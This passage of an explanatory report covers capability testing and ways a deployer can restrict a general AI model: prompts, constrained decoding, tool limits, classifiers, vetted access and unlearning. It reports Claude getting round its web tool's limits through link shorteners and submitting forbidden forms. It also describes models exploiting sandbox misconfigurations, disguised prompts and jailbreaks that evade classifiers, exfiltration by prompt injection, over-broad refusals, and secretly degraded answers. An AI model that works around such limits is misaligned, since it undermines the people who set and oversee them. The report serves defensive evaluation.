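Davidson and colleagues based these estimates on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains were often specific to one kind of task, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic did not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computation. The estimates also can't be applied to current models, because developers have since built some of the techniques into training. But they gave an early reason to distrust tests done only at release. If someone can add an ability later at 1% of the cost of training, many more people can do it than could train the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested leaving a safety margin by starting protective measures before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level.

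### How old the published evidence is

Someone who can't run tests may look for published ones, but these often cover models that were already out of date when tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the tests. For the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points.

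The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the papers with readable full texts gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 scored papers with a stated date, the median gap was 3.52 points, smaller than the headline figure. Papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways, so the smaller figure may not apply to the rest, but the headline figure is less precise than it appears.

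The missing details may be a bigger problem than the age of the models. 21.2% of the full texts about models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on. Just over half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the researchers used a small, cheap model with no tools. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change with a better model. A buyer who reads such a paper can't tell whether its conclusion would change either.

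### Searching for abilities that nobody has named

Protocols, budgets and scaffolds help testers measure an ability they already have in mind. Finding other abilities requires new tasks, which a model can help generate. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, one model acts as the scientist and another, or a copy of the same one, is the subject. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It discards the proposal if it's too similar to existing tasks. Otherwise the subject attempts it several times, and the software adds the result to an archive that guides later proposals.

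With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, from puzzles to legal interpretation, at about ten cents per task. The model solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed a task that required reversing a sentence's words, capitalising them and replacing "dog" with "cat". Human reviewers judged 92.2% of a sample of the tasks to be clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human judgements, but they erred towards passing the model and were less reliable on very difficult tasks. The lower reliability matters because an unexpectedly strong ability would probably show up on those tasks.

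About 20% of proposals were still new at the end of the 5,000 rounds. This roughly indicates how incomplete the search was, since a nearly exhausted search would produce mostly repeats. Even a figure of zero would have shown only that this scientist model had stopped producing new proposals. Repeated runs also ended with similar collections of tasks, so repeating the search may fill few of its gaps. A different scientist model, or people who know an unusual field, would probably add more. The subject model also worked without elaborate tools or long working time, so the method could easily miss an ability that needs hours of work.

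Red-teaming looks for ways to make a system do something harmful or forbidden. Open-ended versions keep an archive of successful attacks and search for new ones that differ from them. This can turn up surprising prompts, but the testers generally begin with a list of harms. *Automated Capability Discovery* points out that such methods don't invent tasks that might reveal an unknown ability. They are most useful for finding new ways to elicit an ability that somebody already worries about.

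Records of real use include a far wider range of tasks than either method, because customers try things that no tester would think of. Since the records rarely show whether the answers were right, they are more useful for finding abilities to test than for proving that the service has them. If a translation company notices that customers keep pasting in Kalamang word lists, it can write a proper Kalamang test.

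### What a test report should state

A test result is useful to someone else only if they know which system it describes and how hard the testers tried. In this invented example, the translation company has tested whether its service can plan delivery routes:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the company hosting it, and the reasoning setting |
| Service | System prompt, scaffold and filters, with a note of which filters were on |
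| Tools | Web search, but no maps and no way to run programs |
| Budget | 1 million tokens per attempt, and one submission without feedback |
| Elicitation | 30 prompts tried on separate tuning tasks, with the results of each |
| Tasks and date | 100 different routes, tested on 1–3 December 2026 |
| Result | No acceptable routes, so a success rate below 3% with 95% confidence, for routes like these in this set-up |

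Someone who connected the service to a map, or let it run programs, would be using a system that the company hadn't tested. If the company could afford it, testing at several budgets would be better than testing at one, because the results would show whether the score was still rising at the largest budget tested.

The report should also state what would make its result out of date. The company should retest each new model version, even if the developer describes it as an improvement. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. The company should also retest if it changes the scaffold, tools, filters or hosting, if somebody publishes a better elicitation technique, if there is evidence that a customer has succeeded at the task, or if prices fall sharply. If an ability costs $500 per success today, a tenfold fall in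 token prices would reduce that to $50, even with the same model and service.

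## Can restricting a general model give back a service with known limits?

Suppose an online shop builds a support assistant to answer customers' questions about orders, deliveries and returns. The general model behind it can also write software, explain tax law and do many other things that nobody at the shop has thought of. The shop can't list all those abilities, but it controls how customers reach the model. The assistant's exposed capability is the part of the model's abilities that customers can reach through it, which can be much smaller than the whole.

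Drexler expected training to leave unneeded abilities out of a service. Most restrictions leave those abilities in the model and block access to them, so the shop can promise only the limits that the restrictions reliably enforce. The shop's assistant starts as a plain chat window connected to the model, which gives users access to nearly everything the model can do with text. The shop then adds restrictions one at a time.

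### Instructions to stay on topic

The cheapest restriction is a system prompt that tells the model to discuss only the shop's business. It requires no engineering and adds little to the cost of a conversation.

Customers do test such assistants. Business Insider reported that in December 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, asked its ChatGPT-based chatbot to write a Python program, and it did. A single case doesn't show how well careful instructions work, but *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and six that companies offer only as a service.

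They gave each model system prompts for 21 jobs, such as helping a bank's customers or scheduling medical appointments. The prompts were fairly thorough, with lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting manipulation and sample refusals. Each job had 50 relevant questions, which three people had checked. The off-topic questions were 3,351 factual exam questions. Another model also disguised each of these for every job by rewriting it to look relevant. For the shop, a disguised question might come from a customer who is returning a chemistry set and needs to know the atomic number of iron.

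The researchers combined the results into one score:

Score = 2AR / (A + R)

Here A is the percentage of relevant questions the assistant accepted, and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. An assistant that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
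|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |

Most of the open models refused fewer than half of the disguised questions. A model that had answered one also tended to answer others in the same conversation. As an assistant for a personnel department, Llama-3.3 at first refused 69% of disguised questions, but only 3% after it had answered one.

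Lei and colleagues tried two remedies, each an instruction added after the customer's message. The first was to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. With this addition, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4%, and still accepted 98% of relevant ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, refused 94% of disguised questions instead of 37%, but accepted only 57% of relevant ones instead of 97%. The second instruction was to reduce the question to its shortest form before answering, which tends to remove the disguise. It raised GPT-5's refusal rate for disguised questions from 63% to 75%, with almost no loss of relevant answers.

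These are 2025 models, and newer ones may follow instructions better. The questions were also harmless, and a shop may not care much if its assistant answers some chemistry questions. But even the best scores don't establish a limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered about one disguised question in 125, and the researchers got GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer an off-topic programming question by disguising it further. The shop's instructions and the customer's message reach the model as parts of the same text, and nothing outside the model makes it follow one over the other. The shop can expect instructions to make off-topic use rarer, but it can also expect the assistant to turn away some customers with relevant questions.

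### Restricting the form of the answer

If the shop only wants to send each message to the right member of staff, the assistant can return one of eight labels, such as "late delivery" or "wrong size", instead of writing sentences. The shop can enforce this with constrained decoding, in which ordinary software controls which tokens the model may output.

Before the software picks each token, it checks a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted output. It sets the probability of each token that would break the rules to zero and scales up the rest:

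p′(t) = p(t)·m(t) / Σ p(s)·m(s)

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 if the grammar allows t at this point and 0 if it doesn't. The sum covers every token s in the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 60%, "late" 30% and "wrong" 10%. No label begins with "Sure", so the software removes it, and "late" rises to 75% and "wrong" to 25%. If the software picks "wrong", the grammar then allows only tokens that continue a label starting with "wrong", such as "size" or "item". The software repeats these steps until the label is complete.

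The guarantee is strong because it doesn't depend on the model. Whatever a customer types, the output is one of eight labels, and a choice among eight conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Even if the model can write a program, it can't return one in a single call.

At three bits per call, a thousand calls can convey up to 3,000 bits, enough for 600 characters at 5 bits each, so a patient customer could in principle extract a short program. If the shop allows 20 messages a day, the limit is 60 bits a day, or about 12 characters. Even a single three-bit answer can do damage if something important depends on it. For example, if the label "refund" triggers an automatic payment, one wrong label costs money.

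The shop can no longer use the model for conversation, and the grammar doesn't ensure that the label is right. If the model assigns 99.9% of its probability to tokens outside the grammar, perhaps because none of the labels fits, the software still picks from the tokens that share the remaining 0.1%. An "other" label helps with this. The shop can also let the model write out its reasoning before it chooses a label, as long as the software discards the reasoning before anyone sees it.

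Constrained decoding is more often used to produce valid JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. The grammar can guarantee that the brackets match and the fields have the right names, which prevents errors in programs that read the output. But if a field contains free text, the model can write almost anything in it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token field can convey about 3,300 bits, over a thousand times as much as a label.

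### Limits on tools

Most customers want an answer, so the shop goes back to free text and gives the assistant tools for looking up orders and paying refunds. The model can only write a request for a refund, and other software decides whether to carry it out.

That software can use an allowlist, a list of the tools it will run, and refuse everything else. The shop can also apply the principle of least privilege, giving each tool only the permissions its job requires. For example, the refund system might pay at most £50 per order and £1,000 a day in total. If that system works correctly, the shop can lose at most £1,000 a day through refunds, even if a customer finds and uses abilities the shop didn't know the model had, because the limit applies to payments, not to the model. The drawback is that a customer owed £80 has to wait for a member of staff.

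Limits on access to information also need to be enforced outside the model. An assistant instructed in its system prompt to open only the current customer's orders can still request another customer's. If the website supplies the customer's identity and the order system returns only that customer's records, the request fails.

HarnessAudit (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents and the software that runs them. Its 210 tasks span eight fields, including online shopping, healthcare and finance, and are ordinary requests with no malicious user. Each task has rules about which tools and records an agent may use and which information agents may pass to one another. Hidden logs capture every tool call, message and access to records, and the researchers compare the logs with the rules after each run.

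They found that agents often broke the rules while completing a task. An agent could give a correct and harmless answer after opening records it had no permission to open. Most violations involved access to records or information passed between agents, and they accumulated as runs got longer. Someone who checked only the final answers would have counted many of these runs as successes. The shop could make the same mistake if its assistant gave the right delivery date but had also read a neighbour's order.

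### When permitted tools combine

Tools that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. If the assistant can read a customer's order history and also open web pages to check a courier's tracking information, it can send private data out of the shop, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. An attacker who gets instructions to the model, for instance through a web page it reads, may be able to exploit this. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 968 larger combinations, not counting the different orders in which the assistant could use them.

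Willison (2025), who writes about software and AI, discussed the limits on a tool that lets Claude fetch web pages. The most useful protection against common attacks was that the tool would not open addresses the model had made up. Developers could get much stronger protection by allowing only particular websites. For the shop, these would be its couriers' tracking pages.

Such rules can still have gaps. The ordinary Claude chat service could open only web addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. Willison (2026), who had been impressed by this design, reported in July 2026 that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it that could expose private information from a user's past conversations.

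A model may also find a gap in its restrictions without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some cases involved forms it should not have submitted or data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

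The link-shortening cases are the most useful for the shop because the limit was outside the model and still failed. A rule about addresses doesn't fully control where they lead. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded with a blunter limit, cutting live web access for internal evaluations. This makes the tests less realistic, but it doesn't depend on the model cooperating or on anyone foreseeing a particular workaround.

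Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further layer. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. If it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic searched records of recent tests run inside its sandbox (a sealed environment), it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find models taking advantage of mistakes in how people had configured the sandbox. The limits that held were the ones people had set up correctly, which is a good reason for the shop to test its refund cap by requesting £51.

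### Checking requests and answers

The shop can also add classifiers to the conversation. One might read each customer message and block those that are off-topic, while another reads each answer and blocks it if it contains computer code or a stranger's address. Because a classifier is separate from the main model, a customer has to get past both. But a classifier is usually a trained model too, so it makes some mistakes and can't guarantee that the limits will hold.

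Even a good classifier for off-topic messages can annoy many people by blocking ordinary ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are off-topic, and the classifier catches 99% of them but also stops 2% of ordinary messages. It will block 99 off-topic messages and 198 ordinary ones, so two thirds of the messages it blocks are ordinary.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the most prominent case of a company using classifiers to release a model it considered too dangerous to release without them. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, under terms that it said restricted the model's use to cybersecurity. In June, it released Fable 5 to everyone and gave a small group of security organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

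Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is more useful to customers than a refusal. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, so the restriction relies partly on what testers know about the weaker model.

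Anthropic deliberately made the biology block broad. It had found that its newest models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. It had not explicitly trained them to do this. Unplanned abilities like this make it hard to know how narrow a block can safely be, so the company sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8.

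According to Anthropic, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, so it isn't a rate of false refusals, though the company admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company reduced the biology blocks by about 85% to cut false alarms, while still excluding fields such as virology and toxicology. If the company was right to remove those blocks, most of the original biology blocks were unnecessary.

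The tests before release were encouraging. Fable 5 made no progress in cybersecurity evaluations that did not try to evade the classifiers. An outside partner tried single harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), and none worked. A programme paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. However, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

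Within weeks, another jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in "over 99% of cases". This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a company can notice repeated attempts and close the account. That is one reason Anthropic requires business customers' data to be kept for 30 days, which some of them will consider a drawback.

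Classifiers can also make a service harder to test. Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Fable 5 would still answer certain requests connected with AI development, but Anthropic would deliberately reduce its effectiveness in a way users couldn't see. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. Someone testing the model on those requests would have recorded a weak result without knowing that a safeguard caused it. After criticism, the company said it would tell users whenever it sent such a request to Opus 4.8, according to a second Fortune report (2026).

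A later model, Claude Opus 5, uses a two-stage check that takes less computation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious ones to a second model to check. If the probe flags 4% of harmless requests and the second model clears nine tenths of those, only 0.4% of harmless requests are blocked. But a harmful request is blocked only if both stages catch it, so if each catches 98%, together they catch only about 96%. The checks also cover files, search results and connected tools, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block.

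### Vetted access

Vetting users restricts who can use an ability rather than what the service exposes. With Mythos 5, security organisations got a model that would answer the cybersecurity questions Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones. One set of weights can therefore support several services that expose different capabilities, and testing one service doesn't establish what the others expose.

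The support assistant could do something similar by discussing refunds only with customers who have logged in and placed an order. This reduces the number of strangers who can experiment with the refund tool, and lets the shop trace whoever does. It also excludes some honest people, such as someone who has received a faulty present and has no account. Vetting doesn't change the model's abilities, so it provides no protection if an approved user misbehaves or someone steals their password.

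### Taking the ability out of the model

All these restrictions leave the model's abilities in place. If a developer could remove an ability, the model would be closer to a service with known limits, and nobody would need to guard that ability. The developer can try to do this before training, by filtering the relevant material out of the data, or afterwards, by unlearning, which is further training intended to erase something the model has learned.

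Unlearning often hides an ability without removing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning could reverse the effects of current unlearning methods. This was true even when they trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, a near-ideal target for unlearning. The model's behaviour changed a great deal, but the ability remained. Removal lasted much longer when they trained a new network, starting from random or partly randomised weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. In tests on language and arithmetic, this could be as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation, which is still a lot for removing one ability.

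Filtering the training data seems to limit a model for longer than methods applied after training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt, so a filtered model may regain some of what its developer removed if the service can search the web or accept long documents.

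Filtering also requires the developer to know which data produces an ability, which is easier for a body of facts than for a skill that a model can build from other skills. In 2026 Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but it still put classifiers on the model and sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. These safeguards were sensible because, by the company's account, Mythos Preview's security skills had emerged from general programming ability, without specific training. Leaving out the tasks may reduce such a skill, but a developer can't remove everything that contributes to it without giving up a good programming model.

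The shop is unlikely to retrain a model so that its assistant can't write Python. It could choose a small model, or fine-tune one for support work, but, as with compression, neither step guarantees that a particular ability is gone.

### Comparing the restrictions

| Restriction | What it bounds | Who or what enforces it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing strictly, though off-topic answers become rarer | The model itself | Which wording will get past them |
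| Eight fixed labels | Information in each answer, to 3 bits | Decoding software | Whether the label is right |
| JSON with a free-text field | The format of the answer | Decoding software | Almost everything about the text |
| Tool limits | Payments, records and websites within reach | The systems that carry out requests | What permitted tools can do together |
| Classifiers | Nothing strictly, though flagged requests and answers become rarer | Usually another trained model | Rates of error on new kinds of request |
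| Vetted access | Who can reach an ability | The provider's staff and login system | What approved users will do |
| Data filtering | Some knowledge stored in the weights | The developer, before training | What the model can rebuild or read in a prompt |
| Unlearning | Often only ordinary behaviour | The developer, after training | How much fine-tuning would restore |

Combining restrictions helps most when they fail for different reasons. If instructions stop 99% of off-topic requests and a classifier stops 95%, and their failures are independent, only 0.05% of such requests get through. But a disguised request that gets past the instructions may also get past the classifier, so the share that gets through could be close to 1%. The refund cap doesn't have this weakness, because the wording of a message doesn't affect how the payment system totals refunds.

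With tool limits in place, the shop can state the most money its assistant can refund in a day and which customer's orders it can open, provided the order and payment systems work as designed. It can't promise that the assistant will never write a Python program, because as long as customers receive free text, that still depends on the model and the classifier. This risk is probably acceptable for a shop, since the program would cost it a few pence in computing. A company whose model can find serious security flaws faces a harder problem, because the text of an answer may itself be dangerous, and limiting the model's tools doesn't contain that text once a user has it.
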